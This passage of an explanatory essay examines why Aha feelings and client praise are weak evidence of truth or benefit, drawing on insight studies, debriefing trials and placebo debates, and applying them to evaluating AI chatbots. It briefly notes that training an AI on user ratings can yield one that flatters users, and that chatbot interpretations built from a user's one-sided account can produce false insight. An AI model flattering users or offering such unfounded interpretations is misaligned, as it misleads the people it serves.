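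These values for h and f are realistic, at least for anagrams. In the first sample of the worldview study, people solved 37% of the anagrams and reported an Aha on 36%. They did both on about 23% of all anagrams, if the published rates are shares of the total, as their sum suggests. That makes h about 0.62 and f about 0.21. In the second sample, they were about 0.58 and 0.25. Some of the Ahas on unsolved anagrams may have come when the answer appeared on the screen, so the true rate of Ahas for wrong ideas could be lower.

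Priming made Ahas less reliable in two ways. In the two sets of words Grimmer and colleagues used, people solved only 27% and 4% of the lures, so b was low. The feeling also became less selective, with people having an Aha on 40% to 50% of the lures they got wrong, compared with about 15% of the random words they got wrong. Even if every correct answer had come with an Aha, at least 56% of the Ahas on lures would have been false in the first set and 90% in the second.

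An evaluator rarely knows b, h or f for the questions people bring to an AI, but can use the formula to decide what to ask about. A programmer whose code runs or fails within seconds starts with mostly good ideas and learns which Ahas to trust. Someone guessing at a relative's motives has many plausible ideas, few of them right, and seldom finds out which.

### Ideas that have no answer key

Most of this research uses puzzles with one correct answer. Researchers designed many of these puzzles so that solving them correctly would produce an Aha, which accounts for some of the link between Ahas and accuracy. In *Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, a reply to Danek and Salvi, Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues argue that it is too early to call accuracy a feature of insight in general. They compare this to calling safety a characteristic of cars without knowing the context.

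In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) studied felt insight on open-ended problems. They first reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each evening for two weeks, then rated the same ideas again six months later. On a seven-point scale, the writers' ratings of their Aha ideas fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. Ratings of ideas without an Aha rose in both groups. The writers still rated their Aha ideas slightly higher than their others (4.33) after six months, so they had overrated the Aha ideas at first, but the feeling may still have been some sign of quality. Physicists and writers differ in many ways besides the kind of problem they work on, and only the participants judged the ideas.

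The second study dealt with both weaknesses. The same 100 people solved word puzzles like the one about crab, pine and sauce, and also invented unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. They rated the strength of any insight after each answer, and two judges scored the inventions. Insight had an average correlation of 0.59 with accuracy on the word puzzles, but only 0.16 with the judges' scores on the inventions. Some of the drop may come from the judges' disagreements, and judges can be wrong about creativity too. Still, for each extra point of insight on the ten-point scale, people rated their own inventions 0.27 points higher, while the judges rated them only 0.08 points higher.

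Many requests for advice, such as how to mend a quarrel, what to write in a wedding speech or whether to change careers, are more like the brick than the word puzzle because they have no single right answer for a feeling to detect. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that the feeling may still be useful because it keeps people working on ideas that nobody can yet evaluate. In the diaries, people felt more inspired and confident on days when they had an Aha, though Ahas might come more easily when people already feel that way.

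### Explanation, understanding and clarity

Philosophers have argued over the same feeling, mostly in connection with science. In *Explanation as Orgasm* (1998), Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist who also works in philosophy, treats the satisfaction of finding an explanation as the reward for a drive, and compares it to sexual pleasure. People seek sexual pleasure for its own sake, and it leads to reproduction often enough for evolution to have favoured it. Similarly, the pleasure of explanation drives children and scientists to explore, which gives them better maps of what causes what. Gopnik accepts that a bad explanation can also satisfy, and argues only that the drive has led to truth over the long run, above all in childhood.

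Even if all of this is right, a long-run average depends on the surroundings. A taste for sugar helped people eat well when most sweet food was ripe fruit, but it doesn't in a sweet shop. For most of human history, people had to work for explanations and could often test them against the physical world. A person who can now get a fluent explanation of anything in seconds gets the feeling of insight without the exploring that made the drive to find explanations reliable.

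J. D. Trout is more critical of the feeling. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), he argues that it is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, because overconfidence and hindsight bias help produce it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to feel, once we know how something turned out, that we could have predicted it. On Trout's view, an explanation is good because it is accurate, whether or not anyone finds it satisfying. For example, doctors who wrongly attributed fevers to an imbalance of the four humours presumably found that explanation satisfying.

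The puzzle results are the best reply to Trout. People can be too sure on average and still feel surer of right ideas than of wrong ones, as they clearly do on word puzzles. In the terms used earlier for ratings, Trout shows that the feeling is inflated in size, but his conclusion also requires that it discriminate poorly between right and wrong ideas. The philosopher Henk de Regt offers another reply in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* (2009). He argues that scientific understanding is a skill, the ability to use a theory, so doubts about the feeling are not doubts about understanding itself. Because this reply does not defend the feeling, it helps an evaluator who can test the skill but not one who has only the user's report.

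Nobody has time to examine everything, so we need a signal that we have thought about a question for long enough. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), C. Thi Nguyen argues that a feeling of clarity serves as that signal, and that someone who can manufacture it can make us stop thinking where it suits them. A conspiracy theory creates this feeling by explaining every event with one plot. A simple numerical ranking of universities or employees can also create it, by making a complicated judgement look settled.

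Good teaching also produces clarity, which is a problem for this argument. If clarity were a reason for suspicion, we should distrust the best teachers most, and we would have no way to decide when to stop questioning an idea. Nguyen recommends only extra care with ideas that are unusually easy and pleasant to accept, as a sensible eater is wary of food engineered to be delicious. This advice is reasonable, but it can't separate a clear truth from a clear falsehood. For that, people need a check that doesn't depend on how the idea feels. The danger can also arise without any intent to deceive, since a company that trains an AI on user ratings can end up with one that flatters its users.

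### Ahas in conversations with an AI

Direct evidence on Aha experiences during AI use is scarce. The most detailed comes from *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), a study of 20 university students programming. Each student did two tasks with GitHub Copilot, running the 2025 model GPT-4.1, and two comparable tasks without any outside help, including web search. The students thought aloud, and every five minutes a pop-up asked whether they had just had an Aha. The researchers looked for signs of a genuine one, such as being stuck and then suddenly pleased, and counted only moments that both they and the student confirmed.

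Students had significantly fewer Ahas with the AI and spent less time generating ideas. But judges rated 32 of the 40 AI-assisted solutions as fully correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones. An evaluator who used Ahas to judge the work would have wrongly favored working without the AI. Having fewer Ahas might matter more if the aim was for students to learn, since people better remember solutions that come with an Aha. The study did not test what the students could do afterwards.

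When students did have Ahas with the AI, the trigger was often something it had written, whereas students working without it had them when they spotted a method or found their own mistake. One student, who had read about a technique but could not implement it, described the moment the AI supplied the code as an Aha, and as the reason "my trust in it built up". The trust may have been deserved in that case. But we can't work out h or f from the totals for each condition, because they don't show how often an Aha came with a correct answer and how often with a wrong one. The researchers' criteria may also have missed some Ahas, since a person who reads a neat explanation can feel a sudden insight without having been stuck first.

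It is an open question whether the puzzle results apply to insights that someone else supplies. The two explanations of why Ahas are accurate lead to different predictions. If an Aha is accurate because the solver's unconscious work is complete, as Salvi and colleagues propose, the explanation does not cover an idea the person merely read. If it is accurate because the idea fits what the person knows, as in the Eureka heuristic, the feeling could also be accurate for ideas from someone else. For example, an experienced programmer who reads a diagnosis of a bug can feel that it fits everything they have seen the program do.

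That fit is weaker evidence when the AI built its answer from what the user had just written. The chatbot knows the sister only through one side of a quarrel, so its interpretation will fit that account whether or not it fits the sister. Wrong interpretations would produce a feeling of insight nearly as often as right ones, so f would approach h. Psychotherapists face a similar risk, for which the philosopher David Jopling coined the term *placebo insight*, meaning an untrue or unfounded self-interpretation that a client takes for self-knowledge.

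A few results from the puzzle studies concern answers that people were given. In the worldview study, people rated claims as less true when they had failed to solve the anagram and were then shown the answer than when they had solved it themselves (6.45 against 7.06 in the first sample). This suggests that people find an answer less convincing when they are given it than when they work it out. Webb and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the solution to an anagram or a maths problem to be truer when it appeared sooner after the problem. The delays in such experiments can be fractions of a second, so the result may not extend to a chatbot that replies in five seconds instead of thirty.

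Researchers could measure h and f for AI answers directly by giving people AI explanations, some correct and some with a planted error, and asking after each one whether it produced an Aha. They would need to test people who know the subject separately from people who don't, because an error that seems wrong to an electrician may give everyone else an Aha.

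## Why a therapy that does nothing can seem to work

People who feel better after therapy may really have improved, but for reasons other than the therapy. In *The Effects of Psychotherapy* (1952), the psychologist Hans Eysenck estimated that about two-thirds of people with a neurosis recover or improve markedly within two years, with or without psychotherapy. (Neurosis was then the usual term for conditions such as persistent anxiety and compulsions.) If that is true, a therapist could see most patients get better without having helped any of them.

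Eysenck combined 19 published reports on more than 7,000 patients. Of the patients in psychoanalysis, 44% had improved, as had 64% of those whose therapists mixed several methods. He compared them with two groups who had had little or no psychotherapy. Among neurotic patients in New York's state hospitals, 72% improved. Among 500 people who had claimed disability insurance for a neurosis and saw only their family doctors, 45% had recovered after one year, 72% after two and 90% after five.

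The comparison was weak, as Eysenck partly admitted. Nobody had assigned the patients to treatments at random, and the state hospitals probably had laxer standards for calling someone improved. The family doctors gave sedatives and reassurance, so their patients did receive some treatment. About a third of the psychoanalytic patients had broken off treatment, and Eysenck counted them as failures. Leaving them out raises the success rate of psychoanalysis from 44% to about 66%. He concluded only that the figures failed to show a benefit, and he called for properly planned experiments. Wampold (2013) notes that psychotherapy at the time meant mainly psychoanalysis, so the figures are also poor evidence about later treatments.

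Researchers who reanalysed Eysenck's untreated patients estimated that half of therapy patients improve within eight weeks, against 2% of untreated ones. That contrast may exaggerate the benefit of therapy, because the untreated patients were insurance claimants who had all been disabled for at least three months, so the group included nobody who recovered quickly.

In 1977 Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined nearly 400 controlled studies and found that the average therapy client ended up better off than about 75% of untreated people. Eysenck's doubts about therapy look too strong today, but he was right that an improvement rate means little without a comparison group.

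In 2014 the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues listed 26 ways in which therapists, clients and researchers can mistakenly believe that a useless or even harmful therapy works. They sorted these ways into three groups. In the first, people see a change that did not happen. In the second, the change is real but something outside the therapy caused it. In the third, the change comes from general features of treatment, such as attention, but people credit the therapy's specific technique.

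### Improvement that never happened

People often judge how much they have improved by remembering how they were before, and they can remember that as worse than it was. If a man's mood is 50 on a 100-point scale both before and after a course of therapy, but he now believes it began at 40, he will sincerely report a ten-point improvement. Michael Conway and Michael Ross showed this effect in 1984 with a study-skills course. Students who took the course later remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while students on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not raise grades, but students who took it reported more improvement than those on the waiting list.

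Clients may also want to please the therapist. Someone who has spent months with a kind listener may find it hard to say at the last session that little has changed. When people first ask for help, they also have a reason to stress how bad things are. If they describe their problems as milder at the end than at the start, the therapist's notes will show progress even if the problems are the same.

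A programme can seem more effective than it is when dissatisfied clients leave. Suppose 100 people start a programme, 40 get nothing from it and quit, and 54 of the remaining 60 say at the end that it helped. The programme can report that 90% of its participants benefited, though only 54% of those who started said so. Eysenck's figure was likewise 44% or 66% depending on whether people who quit were counted.

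Dropout can bias a result in either direction. *Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed trials of a single counselling session after a traumatic event. In the four trials with usable dropout figures, 25% of the people offered the session dropped out, compared with 15% of the others. Rose and colleagues point out that in one trial the people who recovered may have been more likely to drop out, which would have made the session look worse than it was.

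### Improvement that would have come anyway

Many problems fade without treatment, which psychologists call *spontaneous recovery*. *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (2006) describes a trial with 236 adults who had recently lived through a traumatic event. Some had a session where they expressed their feelings about it, some had a session of information about stress, and some had neither. Symptoms fell over six months in all three groups. A counsellor who saw only the first group would have watched people get steadily better after the session, and could not have known that people who had no session were recovering too.

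People may get other help at the same time as therapy. A person who decides to do something about a low mood may start therapy, confide in a friend and begin sleeping properly in the same week. Because therapy is the only formal treatment of the three, they may credit it with improvement that came from the other two.

Regression to the mean is harder to notice, because it needs no recovery and no other help. Suppose the average score on a mood scale is 50 and someone scores 30. Part of that 20-point shortfall reflects how the person generally is. The rest is temporary, and might come from a bad night, a quarrel or a careless answer. We can write each score as a stable part plus a passing part:

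score = stable part + passing part

The passing parts average zero across people, and a person's passing part on one occasion tells us nothing about the next. Two scores from the same person then resemble each other only because of the stable part. So the correlation between first and second scores, written r, equals the stable part's share of the variation between people. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, r is also the share of a shortfall that we should expect to last:

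expected second score = mean + r × (first score − mean)

Suppose scores average 50 on both tests and the correlation between first and second scores is r = 0.6. For people who first score 30, on average 12 of the 20 points below the mean are stable and 8 are temporary. Their expected second score is 50 + 0.6 × (30 − 50) = 38, a rise of eight points without any help.

The expected rise is (1 − r) × (mean − first score), so it is larger for measures that vary more from one occasion to the next. Someone who starts at 30 can expect to rise 2 points if r is 0.9 and 14 points if r is 0.3. Scores above the mean tend to fall, so a person who scores 70 can expect 62 next time. As with repeated ratings of understanding, the rises and falls cancel across a whole population, so the illusion of improvement appears only when people are measured because they were doing badly.

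Many people who turn to an AI assistant for support do so when they feel worse than usual. The woman who quarrelled with her sister opened the chat on one of her worse evenings, and her mood was likely to rise by the weekend whatever the chatbot wrote. For one person followed over many days, the relevant mean is that person's own usual level. Her mood will tend to return to about 50 if that is her usual level, or to about 35 if that is. This effect is weaker for people who chat every morning out of habit, because they chat on good days as well as bad ones.

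Regression to the mean is smaller when the two ratings are closer together in time. Moods change less in ten minutes than in a week, so the correlation r is higher for ratings taken just before and just after a chat than for ratings taken a week apart. Some regression remains, because low scores partly reflect careless or exaggerated answers that people won't repeat.

A control group removes the problem if its members are selected in the same way as the users. Suppose people who wanted to chat on a bad day start at 30 and score 40 a week later, while similar people who were randomly kept from chatting go from 30 to 38. Chatting then accounts for a gain of 2 points, but a company that looked only at its users would report 10. A control group recruited from the general public, with an average near 50, would not help, because its members would not be recovering from a bad day.

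### Improvement from the effort of being treated

Someone who has spent six months and a good deal of money on a therapy has a reason to conclude that it was worth it. Psychologists call this *effort justification*. It can lead people to report a benefit they did not get, but it can also produce a real one if the investment makes them work harder at changing. Placebo effects and features common to most therapies, such as a trusted listener, also produce real changes.

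In these cases, people are mistaken about which ingredient worked. If a therapist has clients hold a magnet while they talk about their fears, and the clients become less afraid, the cause may have been the talking, the hope, or the effort of coming every week. A client who only wants to be less afraid might not care which it was, but it matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to buy magnets or train more therapists to use them.

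### Debriefing after a difficult birth

Psychological debriefing has been popular with people who receive it, and researchers have tested it repeatedly. In a typical session, held soon after a frightening event, a person goes over the event in detail with a trained listener, describes the feelings it caused and hears that such reactions are normal.

In *Randomised controlled trial of midwife led debriefing to reduce maternal depression* (2000), Small, Lumley and colleagues tested debriefing at a large maternity hospital in Melbourne. They recruited 1,041 women who had given birth by caesarean section or with forceps or vacuum extraction. They randomly assigned some of the women to a debriefing session before going home, in which they could talk about the birth with an experienced midwife for up to an hour. All the women received a pamphlet on sources of help. Six months later, 917 women returned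 a questionnaire.

| Six months after the birth | Debriefing | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the session "very helpful" | 43% | not asked |
| Rated the session "helpful" | 51% | not asked |
| Rated the session "unhelpful" | 6% | not asked |
| Scored as depressed | 17% | 14% |
| Said depression had been a problem since the birth | 28% | 22% |
| "Very happy" with their hospital care overall | 29% | 28% |

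Ninety-four percent of the debriefed women who gave a rating called the session helpful, but debriefed women were no less likely to be depressed than women who were not debriefed. The odds of depression (the number of depressed women divided by the number who were not) were 1.24 times as high with debriefing. The 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 1.77, so the result is compatible with a small benefit as well as with harm. Debriefed women scored worse on seven of eight scales of general health, but the difference was statistically significant on only one, which measured how far emotional problems interfered with daily activities.

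The women who praised the session could easily have been sincere. About 83% of those who had one were not depressed six months later, and any of them might have given it some of the credit. But so were about 86% of the women who did not have a session. Both groups also answered a question about their hospital care, and debriefing made almost no difference to how satisfied they were, even though nearly all the women who had a session praised it when asked about it directly.

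The trial has weaknesses. The women knew whether they had been debriefed, and the midwives who led the sessions had also recruited the women. Small and colleagues had planned for 24% of the women in standard care to be depressed, but only 14% were, which made a modest benefit harder to detect. Women who were ill, had sick babies or spoke little English did not take part. The session may also have helped in ways that scales of depression and general health don't measure. For example, a woman might reasonably have found it helpful to learn why her doctor had used forceps.

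The signs of harm did not last. In *Midwife-led debriefing after operative birth*, Small, Lumley and Toomey (2006) sent a survey to the same women four to six years after the birth and found no significant differences in depression or health. Only 51% replied, and they were older and better educated than the rest, so the follow-up is reassuring but not conclusive.

Small, Lumley and Toomey list six randomised trials of debriefing after childbirth, four of which found no benefit. The two smallest found a benefit, but an unusually large share of their control groups were depressed (55% and 32%). Small and colleagues suspect that, in the trial where 55% were depressed, women scored worse because they were disappointed to know they had missed out on debriefing. Such disappointment can also make a useless treatment seem to work, since a treatment looks better when the comparison group does badly.

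### Debriefing after accidents and violence

Banks and police forces have made debriefing compulsory for staff after robberies and shootings, partly to prevent *post-traumatic stress disorder* (PTSD), in which people relive an event through flashbacks and nightmares and avoid reminders of it. Rose and colleagues found 15 trials of single sessions, nine of which they could combine. The sessions did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. The only trial that followed people for 13 months studied patients with burns, and the odds of PTSD were 2.5 times as high among those who had been debriefed (95% interval 1.24 to 5.09). However, the debriefed patients had worse burns to begin with, and more of them were lost to follow-up.

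Mayou, Hobbs and colleagues (2000), in *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, followed people admitted to hospital in Oxford after road accidents. Three years later, patients who had been debriefed reported more psychiatric symptoms, more pain and more trouble in everyday life than those who had not. Among the patients most troubled by memories of the accident at the start, those who had been debriefed still had symptoms, while those who had not had largely recovered. This last result is the most worrying, but it is fragile, because only 61 of the original 106 patients took part in the follow-up, about 17 of them were in this most troubled group, and the debriefed patients in that group had been more badly injured. When Mayou and colleagues adjusted for the injuries, the difference weakened but remained.

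They suggest that going over an accident so early may interfere with normal recovery or encourage people to dwell on the accident. Rose and colleagues add that a session may lead people to expect symptoms they would not otherwise have had. Nobody has established which explanation, if any, is right.

Defenders of debriefing object that these trials did not test the original method, in which groups of emergency workers had a structured discussion lasting two or three hours. The accident victims had about an hour alone with a researcher. Rose and colleagues accept that their conclusions cover only single sessions with individuals, though they describe one trial of group debriefing, with 1,050 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission, which found no differences between the groups it compared. More sessions may work better. *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic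 stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019) found some benefits, but the evidence was too uncertain to recommend such programmes for everyone exposed to trauma.

In a comment published with the review by Rose and colleagues, the psychiatrist Martin Deahl asks whether it is right to deny a control group debriefing, whatever the long-term outcome, when many people find it helpful at the time. He has a point about comfort, but employers made debriefing compulsory because they expected it to prevent illness. For that purpose, as Rose and colleagues put it, client satisfaction is no substitute for evidence.

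### Gratitude after thirty years

People had far longer to form a judgement in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts. Starting in 1939, its staff paired more than 500 boys by similarity and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would join a programme meant to keep him out of trouble. For about five years, counsellors visited the boys' homes and arranged tutoring, medical care and summer camps.

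The criminologist Joan McCord traced the men 30 years after the programme ended and published the results in 1978. About two-thirds of the former members who answered her questions said it had helped them, and some remembered their counsellors with affection. But official records showed that similar numbers in both groups had committed crimes. Men from the programme did worse on several other measures, including repeat offending, illness and job satisfaction. McCord suggested that the boys may have come to depend on help that then stopped, or learned to expect more from life than they got.

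McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and some of the differences may be due to chance, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to prevent crime. The men who replied may also have liked the programme more than those who did not. Still, it is hard to dismiss their answers as premature, because they had had three decades to think about the programme. But none of them could see how his life would have gone if the coin toss had put him in the other group.

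### Matching causes to safeguards

Random assignment accounts for the outside causes, because recovery, other help and regression affect both groups alike. It does less about the first set of causes, because people usually know whether they received the help and can still misremember or flatter in ways that the control group does not. To account for the general features of treatment, an evaluator needs an *active control*, a comparison group that gets a credible alternative activity. People in such a group also have less reason to feel disappointed.

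| Cause | Safeguard | In a chat with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the start as worse than it was | Record the starting point before any help begins | Applies when an app asks users how far they have come |
| Wanting to please | Have an outsider ask, and ask about the outcome without mentioning the help | Probably weaker, as there is no therapist to disappoint |
| Dissatisfied people dropping out | Follow up everyone who started | Applies strongly |
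| Spontaneous recovery | Randomly assigned control group | Applies strongly |
| Other help at the same time | Randomly assigned control group | Applies, especially over weeks |
| Regression to the mean | Randomly assigned control group that qualified in the same way | Applies strongly when people chat on bad days |
| Justifying the effort | Active control that takes as much effort | Weak after one free chat, stronger after months of use or a paid subscription |
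| Attention, hope and expectation | Active control | Applies |

Some of the wish to please may remain when the helper is a chatbot. Some people thank chatbots, and they might also be reluctant to give one a low rating, particularly if the chatbot itself asks for the rating after a warm conversation.

Dropout is likely to be worse with an AI than with a therapist. A therapist knows when a client has left, because the client has to cancel an appointment. A chatbot user who finds the answers useless can close the window and never see a request for feedback. A survey of people who have used an assistant for six months will therefore reach mostly those who liked it enough to stay. To include the others, an evaluator has to record every user at the first conversation and contact them all later, whether or not they came back.

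## Placebo effects and false self-knowledge in psychotherapy

Drug researchers can separate a drug's effect from the effect of expecting it to work. They give some patients the drug and others an identical-looking pill without it, and neither patients nor doctors know who got which. Both groups see an attentive doctor and expect to improve, so a difference between them should come from the drug. The *placebo effect* is the real change that comes from expectation and the treatment setting, rather than from the treatment's presumed active ingredient.

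Nobody can remove the therapy from a conversation and keep everything else the same. One trial tested cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts, in depressed older people. To give the comparison group conversation without therapy, the researchers had therapists steer away from emotional subjects. If a patient complained that her daughter disliked her and never visited, the therapist would ask how many children she had. Gaab, Locher and Blease (2018), in *Placebo and Psychotherapy*, point out that people discuss their feelings even with hairdressers and grocers, so the comparison group missed a normal part of everyday conversation.

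### What counts as a placebo when the treatment is talk

One medical definition calls a placebo a treatment with no direct physical effect on the body, which makes all psychotherapy a placebo. *Psychotherapy and Placebos* (Blease, 2018) explains that the psychologists Irving Kirsch, Bruce Wampold and John Kelley think this makes the concept useless for therapy, and they conclude that researchers should not try to control for the placebo effect when they test psychotherapy. Kirsch also considers the word insulting. He describes a placebo as "sham, fake, false, inert, and empty", and says psychotherapy is none of these.

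The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum defined "placebo" in a way that covers both pills and talk therapy. He divided a treatment's ingredients into *characteristic* ones, which are supposed to produce the cure according to the theory behind the treatment, and *incidental* ones. In an antibiotic, the drug is characteristic and the colour of the pill is incidental. A treatment is a placebo for a disorder if its characteristic ingredients do nothing for that disorder. A therapist can therefore give a placebo in good faith. For example, a therapist might believe that holding a magnet helps clients who in fact get better only because of the talking.

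Some researchers suspect something similar of established therapies. *Common factors* are features that most psychotherapies share, such as a trusted listener, hope and a plausible explanation of the problem. Saul Rosenzweig suggested in 1936 that these features might explain why therapy works, and Wampold is a leading defender of that view today. The main evidence is that therapies with conflicting theories often get similar results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Psychotherapy* (2026) also describes a 1979 study in which anxious and depressed students improved about as much with professors who had no training in therapy as with professional therapists. But similar results don't prove a shared cause, because two therapies could each work through their own technique.

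A trial by Kim, Wollburg and Roth (2012), which Gaab and colleagues describe, tested the idea more directly. It trained people with panic disorder to breathe in a way that either raised or lowered the carbon dioxide in their breath. The theories behind the two methods contradict each other, yet both groups improved equally and stayed better, while people on a waiting list did not improve significantly. The only predictors of improvement were patients' ratings of their relationship with the therapist and their confidence that the therapy would work.

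Gaab and colleagues conclude that a therapy can be a placebo and still help. But besides receiving warmth and hope, both groups practised controlling their breath, which might itself have made panic less frightening.

Blease argues that Kirsch's side and Gaab's have both muddled the concept, although Blease had helped to develop Gaab's position. Scientists who study placebos use "placebo effect" for particular responses of mind and body to the setting of care, so not every psychological effect of therapy is one. Most theories of therapy also treat trust and empathy as necessary, which makes them characteristic ingredients in Grünbaum's sense. This is a fair defence of therapies that emphasise the relationship. But if therapists could add whatever turned out to work to their theories, as a magnet therapist might add talking, no therapy could ever be a placebo.

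Treatments are also hard to separate from comparison conditions because researchers devised interpersonal psychotherapy and present-centred therapy as comparison conditions for trials, and both are now recognised treatments. An evaluator can avoid much of the dispute by stating exactly what the comparison group did not receive.

### How the comparison group changes the result

*The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) combined 333 randomised trials, with 41,480 participants in total. It compared trials that used a waiting list as the control with trials that used usual care, meaning whatever help people would ordinarily get.

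For placebo therapies, Gaab and colleagues cite an older analysis of 21 studies by Baskin and colleagues (2003). It divided placebo therapies into those that matched the real therapy in features such as the number and length of sessions and the range of topics, and those that did not. The table shows therapy's advantage over each comparison group in standard deviations. The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

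| Comparison group | Advantage of therapy | Where the average therapy client would rank in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 0.95 | 83rd percentile |
| Usual care | 0.63 | 74th percentile |
| Placebo therapy, poorly matched | 0.47 | 68th percentile |
| Placebo therapy, closely matched | 0.15 | 56th percentile |

The placebo figures come from a separate and much smaller set of trials, so the differences between rows are rough. The top and bottom figures are compatible because 0.95 measures the benefit of having therapy now rather than waiting for it, while 0.15 measures what a therapy's specific techniques add to an equally long and open conversation with a therapist. The comparison with usual care is most useful to someone deciding whether to seek help, and a college deciding which techniques to teach needs the comparison with a matched placebo.

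Studies that find a benefit are also more likely to be published. When Cuijpers and colleagues adjusted for this, the average advantage across all their trials fell from 0.77 to 0.43. *The effects of psychological treatment of perinatal depression* describes an earlier analysis in which the advantage fell from 0.63 to 0.31 after researchers removed waiting-list trials and trials at risk of bias, then adjusted for unpublished results. That benefit is still useful and is comparable to the benefit of antidepressants.

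The pattern holds across many reasonable ways of combining the trials. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* reports 4,281 meta-analyses, each combining the trials differently. Most showed small to medium benefits, and those that compared therapy with waiting lists showed larger ones.

Researchers have also tried to estimate how much each cause contributes to improvement. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* reports an estimate, based on trials of supportive therapy, that nearly a third of the improvement in depression comes from natural recovery and nearly half from non-specific factors, which leaves roughly a fifth for specific techniques. For many conditions, nobody has the data to make such an estimate. A recent review, *Cognitive behavioural therapy compared to control conditions in treating bulimia nervosa*, found no trial that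 had compared CBT directly with a psychological placebo.

Therapy looks best against a waiting list partly because people on waiting lists improve so little. In the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues combined, people on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and people in usual care by 0.64. That difference of 0.27 is nearly as large as the 0.32 gap between therapy's measured benefit against a waiting list and its benefit against usual care. People who received therapy improved by about the same amount in both kinds of trial.

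Usual care can include real treatment, so this comparison can't show that waiting is worse than getting nothing. A better test is to compare waiting lists with groups who know they will get no treatment in the trial. A review that *Time-Dependent Changes* cites found that therapy had a larger advantage over waiting lists than over these no-treatment groups. Neither group gets treatment, so being on a waiting list may itself slow recovery, though the two kinds of group come from different trials.

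Cuijpers and colleagues mention the suggestion that people on a waiting list put off changing until treatment starts. *The Other Side of the Coin*, which is about the harmful effects of negative expectations, adds that people may drop their own ways of coping while they wait. *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control* warns against assigning people who are ready to change to a waiting list.

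A company that tests a wellbeing chatbot against a waiting list could overestimate how much the chatbot helps. People who expect access next month may put off calling a friend, which would make the chatbot look better than it is. A waiting list accounts for natural recovery and regression to the mean, as *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* notes, but not for placebo effects.

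### What therapists should tell their clients

If common factors such as trust and expectation produce much of therapy's benefit, a therapist who credits a technique may be misleading the client. Gaab, Blease and others argued in 2016 that therapists should "go open" and tell clients how much of the benefit depends on these factors.

In *Psychotherapy, Placebos, and Informed Consent*, Leder replies that the charge of deception rests on confusing mediators with mechanisms. Leder uses *mediator* for something statistically linked to improvement, such as the therapist's empathy, and *mechanism* for the process that produces the improvement. Aaron Beck, a founder of cognitive therapy, held that every successful therapy works by changing how people think, and that common factors help bring about this change. If Beck is right, therapists who give clients this explanation are telling the truth,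 even if CBT's techniques work no better than those of other therapies.

Leder doubts Beck's theory but argues that the findings on common factors don't refute it. Clients should hear that experts disagree about how therapy works, and that several therapies seem to work about equally well. Leder thinks therapists may discuss common factors too, but don't have to.

In *Psychotherapy is still failing patients*, Blease (2021) accepts that a statistical link does not prove cause, but argues that a therapy's theory isn't true just because it offers an explanation, and that trials cannot easily confirm it. Blease also gives a practical reason for telling clients about common factors. Someone who leaves CBT after a bad start may decide that CBT doesn't suit them, when the trouble was their relationship with that therapist. In the web experiment reported in *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors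 Affect Laypersons' Opinions* (Blease and Kelley, 2018), people who read a description of CBT that included common factors gave more weight to the therapist's qualities. A standard description changed opinions no more than no description did.

In a further reply, *How to obtain informed consent for psychotherapy*, Leder adds that two therapies can work equally well without their theories being equally plausible, because a theory can also fail by contradicting itself or other evidence. Leder is right that therapists don't deceive anyone if they present their theory as a hypothesis. Blease's practical reason for telling clients that the relationship matters still holds, since they can use that advice without knowing why it matters. Neither Leder nor Blease would let a therapist present a disputed theory as settled. The same standard would apply to a company that says its chatbot works through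 CBT techniques but has tested it only against a waiting list.

### Why a convincing insight can be false

Psychoanalysis and related therapies aim to give clients insight into the causes of their feelings and behaviour. *Much ado to know myself* (Jopling, 2011) describes their defenders as claiming that these insights fit the facts "like a key fits a lock". As Grünbaum read him, Freud argued that the insights must be true because therapy succeeds, and it can succeed only if the client gains true insight. The argument is valid, but Grünbaum found little evidence for either premise.

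In *Placebo insight*, Jopling (2001) rejects the premise that only true insights can help. Suppose a man keeps ending his relationships, and his therapist suggests that he leaves people before they can leave him, because his mother was often away when he was small.

The man can't easily test this. Jopling argues that therapy puts clients under pressures that make it hard to judge an interpretation on its merits. The man remembers his childhood in fragments and can't know how he would have turned out if his mother had stayed at home. He is also unhappy, and he trusts the therapist, who knows far more psychology than he does.

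Even if the interpretation is false, it can feel like a discovery because it joins scattered memories into one story. People can have an Aha experience about a wrong idea. The therapy can also produce what looks like evidence for the interpretation. After weeks of talking about abandonment, the man may start to dream about it and notice a fear of it in everything he does. He takes this as confirmation, though the therapy helped to cause it. Jopling calls such effects therapeutic artefacts.

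A false interpretation can also bring relief. The man may stop thinking of himself as incapable of love and behave more hopefully with the next person he meets, whether or not his mother's absences contributed to his problem. Jopling compares this to a placebo pill that sets off the body's own healing, hence the term placebo insight. Since placebo insights can bring both conviction and relief, neither shows that an insight is true.

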